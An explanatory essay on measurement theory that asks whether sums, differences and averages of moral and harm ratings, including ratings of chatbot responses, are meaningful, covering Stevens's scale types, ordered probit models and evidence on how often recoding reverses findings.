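# Are differences and sums of moral ratings meaningful measurements?

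## Scales of measurement and what makes a statement about ratings meaningful

A moral rating is a number or ordered category that someone gives to an act, an outcome or an AI response to record how harmful, wrong, good or preferable it is. Psychologists collect moral ratings in surveys. AI developers collect them from people and from other AI models to train and compare chatbots. Analysts then average, subtract and add the ratings. Measurement theory, which mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers have developed since the late nineteenth century, examines when the results of such arithmetic are facts about the thing rated and when they only reflect the numbers someone chose as labels.

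Suppose a safety team rates harmful incidents from 1 (trivial) to 5 (severe). Chatbot A causes three incidents rated 3, 3 and 3, and chatbot B causes three rated 1, 1 and 5. A's total is 9 and B's is 7, so A looks more harmful. But the team chose the numerals 1 to 5 for convenience. If raters are asked only to put incidents in order of severity, the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 would work equally well. Replacing 5 with 10 leaves A's total at 9 but raises B's to 12, so B now looks more harmful, even though nobody has changed a judgment about any incident. A reversal is a change in which of two groups has the higher score, caused by renumbering alone. The averages also reverse, from 3 for A and 2.33 for B to 3 for A and 4 for B. The median is 3 for A and 1 for B under both codings, so it does not reverse.

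The effect can occur with ordinary data. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, repeats an example that F. S. Roberts published in 1994, in which one group of people scores 4, 4 and 4 and another scores 5, 4 and 1. The first group has the higher mean, 4 against 3.33. Roberts then renumbers the five categories as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which gives the second group the higher mean, 101 against 100.

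### Measurement as a mapping

According to the representational theory of measurement, the most influential mathematical account of measurement, to measure is to map relations among things onto relations among numbers. For example, anyone can lay two rods side by side and see which is longer without using numbers. A scale of length assigns the longer rod the larger number, so people can then learn about the rods by calculating. But numbers stand in many relations to one another, and some of these may not correspond to any relation among the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives an example close to moral ratings. When people rate how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increases in strength of opinion.

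For harm, the natural relation to start from is "at least as harmful as". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out the two properties that such an ordering needs. It must be transitive, so that if incident a is at least as harmful as b, and b is at least as harmful as c, then a is at least as harmful as c. It must also be connected, so that of any two incidents, at least one is at least as harmful as the other. If a rater finds a leaked home address worse than a racist insult, the insult worse than a bad medical tip, and the tip worse than the leak, no numbers can represent these judgments, because the leak's number would have to be greater than itself. For a finite set of incidents, any ordering with both properties can be represented by numbers.

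*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this kind of check for AI systems, in which researchers establish that a comparison is transitive and consistent across repeated tests before asking what type of scale it supports. An ordinary rating form doesn't include this check, because a rater who ticks a box from 1 to 5 never compares two incidents directly. The order of the numbers is transitive whatever the rater thinks, so a completed form is no evidence that the rater's own comparisons would have been transitive.

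Where one suitable mapping exists, others usually do too. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, therefore divided the subject into two problems. The representation problem is to show that the relations among the things being measured have the same structure as some chosen relations among numbers. The uniqueness problem is to find out how different the numbers could have been while still preserving that structure. An admissible recoding changes the numbers but keeps everything the scale records about the attribute, meaning what the rating should measure (harmfulness, say). Converting inches to centimeters is an admissible recoding of length. If the safety team's form records only which incidents are worse than which, then replacing 5 with 10 is an admissible recoding of harm.

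Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible recoding of the numbers in it. In their example, today's maximum temperature is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The ratio of the two is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in centigrade, where the readings are 43.3 and 37.8, so the claim that the ratio is 1.10 is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences are the same in both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 19/20, or 0.95, of the second, and it is still 0.95 of the second after all three readings are converted to centigrade.

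"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a meaningful statement can be false. "A's ratings add up to more than B's" fails the test even though it is intelligible and, in the original coding, true, because it has no settled truth value as a claim about harm. Suppes and Zinnes make a similar point about temperature. Once someone specifies Fahrenheit, a claim about the ratio of two temperatures is unambiguously true or false, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. They add that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish Fahrenheit from centigrade, and that the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

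The idea is less absurd for harm. Good evidence that the step from 3 to 5 on the team's form is exactly as large as the step from 1 to 3 would rule out the coding with 10. Similar evidence about the other steps could leave so few admissible recodings that the comparison of totals would become meaningful. Whether a statement about moral ratings is meaningful is therefore partly an empirical question.

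Even the people who built the theory have reservations about the definition. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, go further and say it is unclear when invariance under admissible recodings is an adequate criterion at all. The representational theory has also lost some of its standing among philosophers, partly because critics find that it describes actual measurement procedures poorly. Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, replies that the theory was never meant to describe procedures. That seems right for its use here, which is to work out what must be true of the ratings before a given comparison can be a fact about harm, not how to rate an incident. A reversal like the one between A and B is a sound reason for doubt whatever the final theory of meaningfulness turns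 out to be.

### Stevens's four types of scale

The standard classification of scales, which predates the formal definition, comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens and grew out of a dispute over loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured. One member held that any quantitative law about sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add sensations, as laying rods end to end defines the addition of lengths. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. For example, if the values can be squared or cubed without making the scale less useful, it is not even an interval scale.

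His four types are below. "Yes" means that claims of that kind are meaningful on a scale of that type.

| Scale | Admissible recodings | Everyday example | Order ("more than") | Differences ("this gap is twice that one") | Ratios ("twice as much") | Comparing means | Comparing medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | x → f(x), f any one-to-one function | Numbers on football players' shirts | No | No | No | No | No |
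| Ordinal | x → f(x), f any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | Yes | No | No | Not in general | Yes |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length in meters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each scale in the table records more than the one above it and has fewer admissible recodings. A nominal scale records only whether things are the same or different, so the one useful summary is a count of how many things fall in each class. An ordinal scale adds order. An interval scale adds the ratios of differences, but its unit and zero are set by convention, so an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. On a ratio scale, only the unit is set by convention. The same subject can have scales of different types. For example, calendar dates form an interval scale, but the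 length of time between two dates is on a ratio scale.

Some claims in good journals need a ratio scale but don't have one. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) criticize a published finding that people in lower-income countries who received cash "gained three times more happiness" than recipients in richer ones. This comparison requires happiness to be a quantity like length, and they know of no evidence that it is. Calling something "twice as harmful" likewise requires harm to be such a quantity.

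Most moral ratings are Likert-style ratings, in which people choose among a few ordered categories that analysts usually code 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. This format alone establishes only an order. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists use widely and effectively are ordinal. He wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means or standard deviations from such scales, but he tolerated the practice because it often leads to fruitful results. Statisticians have disputed ever since whether a scale's type should restrict the choice of statistics at all.

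The "yes" for medians on an ordinal scale needs a qualification. With an odd number of ratings, the median is one of the ratings, and it stays the middle one when the categories are renumbered in the same order. With an even number, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle ratings, and renumbering can reverse comparisons between such averages. For example, middle ratings of 3 and 3 give a higher median than 1 and 4 (3 versus 2.5), but if the top two categories become 6 and 7, the second pair's median is higher (3.5 versus 3). Reporting the lower of the two middle ratings avoids the problem. Pedersen and colleagues also recommend the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratings) as independent of the choice of ordinal scale, but this is a mistake. A's geometric mean is 3 and B's is about 1.7, but recoding 5 as 100 raises B's to about 4.6, above A's.

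The four types are not exhaustive. Suppes and Zinnes add the absolute scale, which permits no recoding, with counting as their example. In incident reports, "B caused one incident in the top category and A caused none" is a count, and it stays true under every increasing recoding. Suppes and Zinnes also describe scales that are only approximately of a given type. If people can reliably say which of two differences is larger, and there are 20 or more things to compare with no wildly uneven gaps among them, the order of the differences determines the numbers fairly closely, up to a choice of unit and zero. With only three things, that order may hardly constrain the numbers. A scale can therefore fall between ordinal and interval, and such a scale supports statements with a margin of error.

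### Why means survive some recodings and not others

Let A have n incidents with ratings x₁, …, xₙ and mean x̄, and let B have n incidents with ratings y₁, …, yₙ and mean ȳ. Suppose x̄ > ȳ. On an interval scale an admissible recoding replaces each rating x by ax + b, with a greater than 0. A's new mean is

(1/n) Σ(axᵢ + b) = a · (1/n) Σxᵢ + b = ax̄ + b,

and B's is aȳ + b by the same steps. The claim that A still has the higher mean is now

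ax̄ + b > aȳ + b.

Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by a, which is positive, gives the original x̄ > ȳ. The two claims are therefore either both true or both false, so the comparison of means is meaningful on an interval scale.

Suppes and Zinnes prove this for groups of unequal size too, using the mean temperatures of January and February as the illustration. It works because b is added to each mean exactly once, however many items there are. A total over n items increases by nb and a total over m items by mb, and these cancel only when n equals m. Suppose one chatbot causes three incidents rated 2 and another causes a single incident rated 5. The totals are 6 and 5. If the same categories are numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the totals become 3 and 4, and the order reverses. An interval scale therefore allows comparisons of totals over equally many items, where the total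 is n times the mean, but not in general over different numbers of items.

On an ordinal scale an admissible recoding replaces x by f(x), where f need only be increasing. The mean of the recoded ratings is (1/n) Σf(xᵢ), and in general nothing can be pulled out of that sum and canceled. The two chatbots show what goes wrong. Write p, q and r for the codes of categories 1, 3 and 5, so that p < q < r. A's total is 3q and B's is 2p + r. B comes out ahead exactly when 2p + r > 3q, which rearranges to

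r − q > 2(q − p).

B is ahead if the step from category 3 to category 5 is more than twice the step from category 1 to category 3. In the original coding, both steps are 2, so A leads. When category 5 is coded as 10, the steps are 7 and 2, so B leads. Comparing the totals therefore depends on the relative size of the two steps, which cannot be determined from the order of the incidents.

Some comparisons of means hold under every increasing recoding. If one chatbot's incidents are rated 5, 3 and 2 and another's are rated 4, 3 and 1, then the first chatbot's worst and mildest incidents are each worse than the second's, and their middle incidents are equally bad. The first chatbot therefore has the higher mean under any increasing recoding. This is why the table has "not in general" for means on an ordinal scale. It also supports Suppes and Zinnes's remark that there is no simple yes or no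 answer to whether an operation suits a scale. The answer depends on the whole statement in which the operation occurs.

### Structure, procedure and noise

A critic who complains that harm ratings "aren't real measurements" may mean that harmfulness itself has no quantitative structure, that it has one but this rating form fails to capture it, or just that the ratings are noisy. People often confuse these complaints, but each requires different evidence.

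Quantitative structure is a property of the attribute. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, describes this structure using axioms that go back to the mathematician Otto Hölder. Any two unequal degrees of the attribute differ by some further degree of the same attribute, degrees add up to the same result in any order or grouping, and there are no gaps. Length has this structure, but harmfulness might not. Michell's main point is that the claim that an attribute is quantitative is an empirical hypothesis and may be false. He separates the scientific task of testing that hypothesis from the instrumental task of devising a procedure that yields numbers, and he thinks psychology skipped the scientific task. He blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Under that definition, any rating form with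 instructions measures something. Michell checked 44 books in a university's psychology library and found that 39 defined measurement on Stevens's pattern. None came close to the current definition in physics, where measuring means estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

Evidence that an attribute is a quantity can be indirect. Michell notes that all the evidence for temperature and density is indirect, since nobody can add them by putting objects together, the way one adds lengths by laying rods end to end. So harm could still be a quantity even though there is no obvious way to add one harm to another.

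Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, uses depression to illustrate Michell's later account of how an attribute could have an order and nothing more. Patient A may be more depressed than B because of a greater proneness to suicidal thoughts, and B more depressed than C because of a greater vulnerability to anxiety. Both differences are real, but they differ in kind, and on Michell's view neither is larger than the other. Harm could easily be similar. What makes a leaked medical record worse than an insult may have little in common with what makes a fatal dosage error worse than the leak. Larroulet Philippi does not think this argument defeats those who hope to measure such attributes, because they need not accept Michell's description of what they are trying to measure, but he leaves them with the burden of showing that it can be measured.

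He also points out a very common mistake. People introduce ordinal scales by saying that we do not know the distances between the categories, but if the attribute really is only ordinal, there are no distances to know. Stevens warned that means of ordinal ratings are in error to the extent that the successive intervals are unequal in size. His warning has the same problem, because it makes sense only if the attribute has intervals, which is the question at issue.

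Even if harm is a quantity, a rating form can fail to capture it. Raters might use category 1 for a narrow band of trivial harms and category 5 for everything from a lost job to a death, so that equal steps on the form correspond to very unequal steps in harm. Pedersen and colleagues use the term "problem of coordination" for the unknown relation between a recorded number and the attribute, and they illustrate it with memory. In their example, recall falls by 0.30 over time among people who studied a list lightly and by 0.16 among people who studied it well. Recall rates can be compared this way because they come from counting, but the comparison doesn't show that the first group's memories weakened more. If the relation between recall and memory strength is curved, both groups may have lost the same amount of strength, and the example's figures were calculated on that assumption. Similarly,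 if one chatbot's share of harmful answers fell further than another's, we would need a further argument to show that its underlying tendency to do harm also fell further.

Fitting a statistical model to the ratings does not automatically make differences and sums meaningful. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an ongoing disagreement about item response theory, a family of models that infer a hidden trait from answers to test questions. Some researchers treat the inferred values as an interval or ratio scale. Others reply that any increasing transformation of the values gives an equally valid model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that evaluating generative AI is a kind of measurement problem that social scientists know well, and that developers should debate what a concept means as well as whether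 an instrument validly measures it.

Noise is separate from both. It is how much the ratings would vary if the same rater judged again or another rater took over. Collecting more ratings reduces its effect on an average but doesn't affect the spacing of the categories. If a thousand raters agreed that A's incidents are 3, 3 and 3 and B's are 1, 1 and 5, the reversal would remain. Similarly, Pedersen and colleagues say that successfully replicating an effect has no bearing on whether the statement about it is meaningful. An instrument can also be noisy without losing its scale type. A bathroom scale may give a slightly different weight each morning, but it still makes sense to say that one person weighs twice as much as another.

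The questions overlap in one respect, because calling a discrepancy an error assumes that the attribute has one definite value. Two readings of a table leg conflict only if the leg has one definite length. When two raters give the same incident a 3 and a 5 and an analyst records 4 as the better estimate, the analyst assumes that there is one correct degree of harm and that the raters missed it by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the fifth category is coded as 10 instead of 5, the same two ratings average 6.5, which is between the fourth and fifth categories.

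## Averaging ordinal ratings: the dispute and the evidence

Psychologists, economists and AI developers routinely average Likert-style ratings, although many writers on method tell them not to. The rule against averaging comes from Stevens's list of the statistics that each type of scale permits, which allows means only for interval and ratio scales. Following this list, textbooks recommend a t-test, which compares means, for interval and ratio data, and a test such as the Mann–Whitney U, which uses only rank order, for ordinal data. If the rule is right, much published research on happiness, depression and self-esteem is unsound, and so is any ranking of chatbots by mean harm rating.

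### The argument for a ban and the statisticians' reply

Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, reconstructs what he considers the best argument for the rule, which he finds most clearly stated in Michell's work:

1. An ordinal scale records only order, so every increasing recoding is admissible.
2. A conclusion follows from measurements only if it stays true under every admissible recoding.
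3. An increasing recoding can change which of two groups has the higher mean.
4. Therefore, a higher mean on an ordinal scale does not establish that a group has more of the attribute on average.

The reason to accept premise 2 is that rejecting it allows contradictory conclusions from the same data. In the safety team's example, coding the top category as either 5 or 10 preserves the order, but the choice changes which chatbot has the higher mean. An analyst who trusted the means under both codings would have to conclude that each chatbot's incidents were more harmful than the other's.

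The argument does not support a blanket ban on comparing means, because premise 3 is only that a recoding can reverse the means, and in some cases none can. One group's ratings stochastically dominate another's if the share of its ratings at or below each category is never larger than the other group's, and is smaller for at least one category. The dominant group then has the higher mean under every increasing recoding. Larroulet Philippi's example uses American survey data that the economist Richard Easterlin published in 1974. In the highest income group, 4% of people were "not very happy" and 41% were "fairly happy" or less. In the lowest, the figures were 13% and 68%. The richer group therefore has the higher mean whether the three answers are coded 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 100, and a blanket ban would discard this valid conclusion.

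Many statisticians instead reject the rule because a statistical test concerns only the numbers recorded. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains that the guarantees behind a t-test rest on assumptions about how errors are distributed, none of which concerns the type of scale. He illustrates what worries Stevens's followers with an example in which four people rate their satisfaction with life. Two pet owners choose the top two categories and two people without pets choose the bottom two. A t-test finds no significant difference between the groups when the ratings are coded 1 to 4 (p = 0.106), but a highly significant one when they are coded 0, 1, 1000 and 1002 (p < 0.001). The Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.33 both times. Both pet owners gave higher ratings than either person without a pet, so no order-preserving recoding can reverse the direction of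 the difference, but whether the t-test finds it significant still depends on the codes.

Williams answers that a researcher may have no interest in whether her result would hold for the codes 0, 1, 1000 and 1002. He also objects that Stevens's criteria are too loose to support strict rules. Under them, someone could obtain an interval scale of film quality just by asking people whether *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* differ more than *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather*, even if they had no sensible way to answer. This is a fair criticism of Stevens, but it does not affect the four-step argument, which needs only premises 1 to 3. Williams's first point is stronger. It succeeds if the researcher's conclusion is about the codes, but most researchers want a conclusion about satisfaction.

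### From a result about numbers to a claim about an attribute

In *Measured Inference*, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson (2025) uses this distinction to develop a position between two camps. He calls them "statistical libertarians", who think measurement theory places essentially no limits on statistics, and "measurement bureaucrats", who follow Stevens. He imagines a chief executive, worried about sexual harassment in her company, who asks 50 randomly chosen employees to rate their satisfaction with its harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1, and the difference is significant on a t-test. Mayo-Wilson asks whether she may conclude that men and women are satisfied to different degrees.

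Libertarians defend comparing average ordinal ratings because, if the averages differ, the two distributions of answers must differ too. Bureaucrats object that the answers are only ordinal. Mayo-Wilson thinks each side is right about a different kind of hypothesis. A statistical hypothesis describes how probable various data are in one particular set-up, such as how often men and women in a company would circle each number on a satisfaction form. The t-test bears on this hypothesis and needs no measurement theory. A research hypothesis extends beyond the set-up, to attitudes or to what people will do. An executive who wants to know about those can't rely on the t-test alone. Even a difference between the distributions doesn't settle which group is more satisfied, because recoding the answers with different numbers in the same order may reverse which group has the higher average.

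His main scientific example is the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 critique of memory experiments. As in the earlier example of lists studied lightly or well, one group's recall can fall further than another's even if its memories weakened by the same amount or less. If the recall rate is the square root of memory strength, for example, a fall in recall from 0.50 to 0.35 is a loss of about 0.13 in strength, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is a loss of 0.17. Loftus proved that if recall is a linear function of memory strength, a larger fall in recall does imply a larger loss of strength.

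A psychologist could answer that she studies recall itself and makes no claim about a hidden strength. Mayo-Wilson accepts this if recall rates matter in their own right, for example because they predict performance on other tasks. But then the differences in recall rates must predict that performance, since otherwise nobody has a reason to care which group's rate fell faster.

He generalizes Loftus's result to every type of scale. Take a claim about numbers, such as "this chatbot's responses have a higher mean harm rating than that one's", and the matching claim about the attribute, "this chatbot's responses are more harmful on average". The step from the first to the second is valid if two conditions hold:

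1. The claim about the attribute is meaningful, so that it has the same truth value on every admissible scale for the attribute.
2. The numbers used are themselves one of those admissible scales.

By condition 2, the claim about the numbers is one version of the claim about harm. By condition 1, the versions are either all true or all false. So if the claim about the numbers is true, the claim about harm is true. A comparison of means meets both conditions if harm has an interval scale and the codes 1 to 5 rise linearly with it. These are assumptions about harm and about raters, so no property of the t-test can justify them.

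The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Mayo-Wilson's example, two cross-country teams race and the officials record only finishing places. Places are not an admissible scale of time, since the gap between first and second place may be one second or one minute. But if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team certainly has the faster average time. The same is true whenever one team's places stochastically dominate the other's.

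Mayo-Wilson doubts that satisfaction with harassment policies has an interval scale. He suggests that the executive probably wants to predict behavior, such as whether productive women will leave within the year, and for that she needs data linking survey answers to departures. An AI developer could likewise check whether mean harm ratings of past chatbots predicted later complaints from users. If they did, the mean would be a useful predictor whether or not it measured harm. This is probably the best defense of averaging ordinal ratings, but each use needs its own evidence, since a mean that predicts complaints may not predict injuries.

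### Scales that record more than order

Both camps tend to assume that an analyst either knows that all the steps of a scale are equal or knows nothing about them. Larroulet Philippi argues that researchers usually have partial knowledge of the steps, and that comparing means often requires only a little.

His example uses the Mohs scale of hardness, on which a mineral gets a higher number than any mineral it can scratch. One set of minerals has the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 3. The means are 3.5 and 2.5, but neither set dominates, because the first contains both the softest mineral and the hardest. Both sets contain a 2 and a 3, and cancelling these leaves 1 and 8 in the first set and 2 and 3 in the second. The first set is therefore harder on average exactly when the difference in hardness between 1 and 2 is smaller than the difference between 3 and 8. A geologist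 can believe this without believing that all the steps on the scale are equal.

Certainty is not necessary either. Call the hypothesis that the first set is harder H, and the condition on the steps K. The data establish that H is true if and only if K is. If H and K were independent before the measurement, then by Bayes's rule the probability of H after it is

P(H) · P(K) / [P(H) · P(K) + P(not H) · P(not K)].

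If H started at 50%, it ends at whatever probability the geologist gives to K. The data support H whenever K is more likely than not.

Larroulet Philippi shows that it is incoherent to always give K a probability of exactly one half on an ordinal scale, as a defender of the ban might do to argue that the data never support anything. Suppose a third set has the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 7. It is harder than the second set only if the distance from 3 to 7 exceeds the distance from 1 to 2. This condition is stricter than the one about 3 to 8, because 8 is harder than 7, so the two cannot both have a probability of one half.

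He adds that the Mohs scale, the standard textbook example of an ordinal scale, was never merely ordinal. Friedrich Mohs chose his ten reference minerals so that the steps between them would not be too unequal. He tested many specimens with a file, noting their resistance and the noise they made. Modern indentation tests suggest that each step is roughly 60% larger than the one before, except the last, which is much larger. The steps are far from equal, but Mohs knew enough about them to compare averages safely in many cases.

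The same reasoning applies to the two chatbots whose incidents were rated 3, 3, 3 for the first and 1, 1, 5 for the second. The first did more harm in total only if the step from 3 to 5 is less than twice the step from 1 to 3. An analyst who knows that raters put everything from a lost job to a death in category 5 might give that condition a 20% probability. For her, the ratings are evidence that the second chatbot did more harm, even though its mean rating is lower.

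Two things limit how far this helps with moral ratings. The first is that Mohs had a file to test hardness, and it is less obvious what could test harm. Larroulet Philippi suggests calibrating a scale with cases where the answer is already known. People struggling to survive a civil war are surely less happy on average than people living rewarding lives in peace, so if their ratings do not show dominance, we can learn something from the ratings about the sizes of the steps. A safety team could try this with sets of incidents whose order of total harm nobody disputes. The second, deeper limit is that the approach requires K to be either true or false. If, as Michell holds, some attributes have only order, there may be no fact about whether one step in harm is larger than another, and then an analyst cannot sensibly assign a probability to it.

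### The threshold model

How often does the choice of method change the answer in practice? Much of the evidence relies on the threshold model, in which a rating reveals only the band where a hidden value falls. Suppose raters judge how good a chatbot's responses are on a scale from 1 to 5. In the model, each response has a hidden value on a continuous line, and four thresholds cut the line into five bands. The rater reports the band. If a chatbot's hidden values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of its ratings in category k or below is

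Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ),

where τₖ is the threshold at the top of category k and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This version is called ordered probit. The analyst fixes two thresholds to set the unit and the zero of the hidden line, and software then finds the other thresholds, the means and the standard deviations that best fit the observed shares. The steps between thresholds do not have to be equal.

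The table below shows two invented chatbots, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Chatbot C is steady, and chatbot D is sometimes brilliant and sometimes terrible.

| Chatbot | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating | Hidden mean | Hidden standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 4.00 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 13% | 10% | 14% | 16% | 47% | 3.73 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

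C has the higher mean rating even though D has the higher hidden mean. D's best responses have hidden values of 6 or 7, but a rater can give them no more than 5. The bottom category also cuts off D's worst responses, but D's values center near the top of the scale, so the top category cuts off more.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, document this kind of error. They call an analysis "metric" if it treats the category numbers as quantities, as a t-test does. They surveyed 68 articles in leading psychology journals that analyzed ordinal data, and every one used a metric analysis. They then showed that such analyses can find effects that do not exist, miss effects that do, and reverse the order of two means. Williams, summarizing their work, notes that averaging several questions does not solve the problem. Kruschke gives an example from real film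 ratings in a blog post of the same title (2018). For one pair of films, the metric and ordered probit analyses give strong but opposite results, and the ordered probit model fits the ratings much better. Liddell and Kruschke warn that no metric analysis offers a sure way to detect these errors.

These results count as errors only if the threshold model is right. A reader who doubts the model's assumption that responses reflect normally distributed hidden values has less reason to say that the t-test was wrong about the films. Defenders of averaging also cite simulations in which metric and ordinal analyses usually give much the same results, but this agreement does not show that either analysis has found the true order of the hidden means.

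### Bond and Lang's reversals and the reply from medians

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that ordered probit does not solve the problem with comparing means. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), they show that it can rank two groups by average happiness only if the groups' variances are exactly equal. If the variances differ, some increasing transformation of the hidden scale reverses the ranking.

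Chatbots C and D show how this works. Replace each hidden value h with −e^(−bh), where b is a positive number. This function is increasing, so it keeps the order of all responses, and if the thresholds move with the values then every rating stays the same. No set of ratings could reveal which version of the hidden scale is correct. For a normal distribution, the mean of the transformed values is −exp(−bμ + b²σ²/2). Setting the two chatbots' means equal gives

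b = 2(4.3 − 4.0) / (2.5² − 0.5²) = 0.1.

When b is 0.1, each unit on the old hidden line counts for about 10% less than the unit below it, and the chatbots tie. For any larger b, C is ahead. A mild change in the assumed shape of the hidden scale therefore undoes the correction that ordered probit made.

In a companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang apply the argument to nine well-known findings. These include the Easterlin Paradox (richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but people do not grow happier as their country grows richer), the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. They report that none of the findings follows from the ratings without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

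Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, reply that researchers should compare medians. An increasing transformation changes the median's value but leaves it in the middle, so it cannot reverse the order of two medians. In a normal distribution the median equals the mean, so an ordered probit model that allows for unequal variances already estimates the medians. Chen and colleagues conclude that the nine findings hold as claims about medians. They also develop an estimator that does not assume a normal or even a symmetric distribution, and use it to confirm the Easterlin Paradox in American survey data. In the invented example, D's hidden median is 4.3 and C's is 4.0, and D's median stays higher for every value of b.

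Switching to medians works, but it changes the question, which may be unacceptable for harm. A median ignores how bad the worst cases are. If 51% of a chatbot's responses are harmless and the rest are catastrophic, its median response is harmless. A safety team usually cares most about the rare severe cases, and it should not switch to medians just because recoding the scale doesn't change how they compare. Medians of recorded ratings are also coarse. For example, C and D both have a recorded median of 4, and only the fitted model distinguishes them.

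Bond and Lang's critique also applies to stochastic dominance. Dominance guarantees the order of the hidden means if all responses in a category have the same hidden value, but values can vary within a category. *Causal identification with subjective outcomes* (Goff, 2022) explains that one group's ratings may therefore dominate another's while its hidden mean is lower, for instance if its members sit at the bottom of each band. The paper also proves a more encouraging result for experiments. If random assignment makes the treatment independent of how people use the scale, and the treatment does not change how they use it, the difference in mean ratings is a positively weighted combination of the treatment's effects on the hidden values. Under these conditions, a change to a chatbot that improves some responses and worsens none cannot lower the mean rating, but if it improves some and worsens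 others, the difference in mean ratings may have the wrong sign.

### How uneven a scale must be for a reversal

Bond and Lang prove that reversals are possible, but a reversal may require an absurd recoding. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure how extreme the recoding would have to be. They found 97 eligible papers on life satisfaction and happiness published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. They could reproduce 73 of these, covering 1,610 regressions and 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they calculated the least uneven recoding that would change its sign.

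Their method relies on the fact that the difference between two groups' means is a sum over the steps of the scale, with each step's size multiplied by the difference in the share of ratings above it. The shares of C's ratings above categories 1, 2 and 3 exceed D's by 0.13, 0.23 and 0.22, but D's share above category 4 exceeds C's by 0.31. With equal steps of 1, C's lead is 0.13 + 0.23 + 0.22 − 0.31 = 0.27. If the last step is about 1.9 times as large as each of the others, the lead disappears. When all the differences have the same sign, which is the condition for stochastic dominance, no recoding can reverse the result.

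Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness with an index: the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. The index is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole range. To find out which values are realistic, they asked about 1,100 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the categories on a line with sliders to show the distances they had meant. The average index was between 0.15 and 0.20. About 36% of people who passed the checks said they had wanted equal steps, and very few had an index above 0.5. If three of the four steps on a five-point scale are equal, an index of 0.15 to 0.20 means that the remaining step is about 1.7 to 2 times as large as each of the others.

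For about 60% of the 28,522 estimates, some recoding can reverse the result. The share falls to about 25% when recodings are no more uneven than the sliders suggest. Most of the estimates are for background variables that the papers do not discuss. Among the estimates that the papers rely on, fewer are reversible, and realistic recodings reverse almost none of those that were significant at the 5% level.

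Statistical significance is more fragile. Of the estimates that papers relied on with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% can lose their significance under a realistic recoding. But 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant at the 5% level under any increasing recoding. Comparisons of effect sizes are the least robust. Averaged over nine studies, the ratio between the effect of unemployment and the effect of a unit increase in the logarithm of income can be anywhere from −2 to −5 under realistic recodings. Estimates of how much money would make up for losing a job can therefore differ greatly.

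These results show that both sides of the original dispute were partly wrong. Treating life satisfaction ratings as purely ordinal would cast doubt on many findings that hold under any realistic spacing of the scale points. But averaging the ratings without checking whether the result depends on that spacing can mislead when the difference is small or the conclusion is about relative size.

### What carries over to moral ratings

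The same arithmetic applies to moral ratings, since it depends only on the share of ratings in each category. Estimates for attitudes other than happiness can also be reversed in principle. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced another 23,104 estimates from 16 papers that used rating scales for other attitudes, and found that some recoding could reverse 58% of those about trust, 56% of those about risk and 44% of those about political preferences, compared with 41% of happiness estimates from the same five journals.

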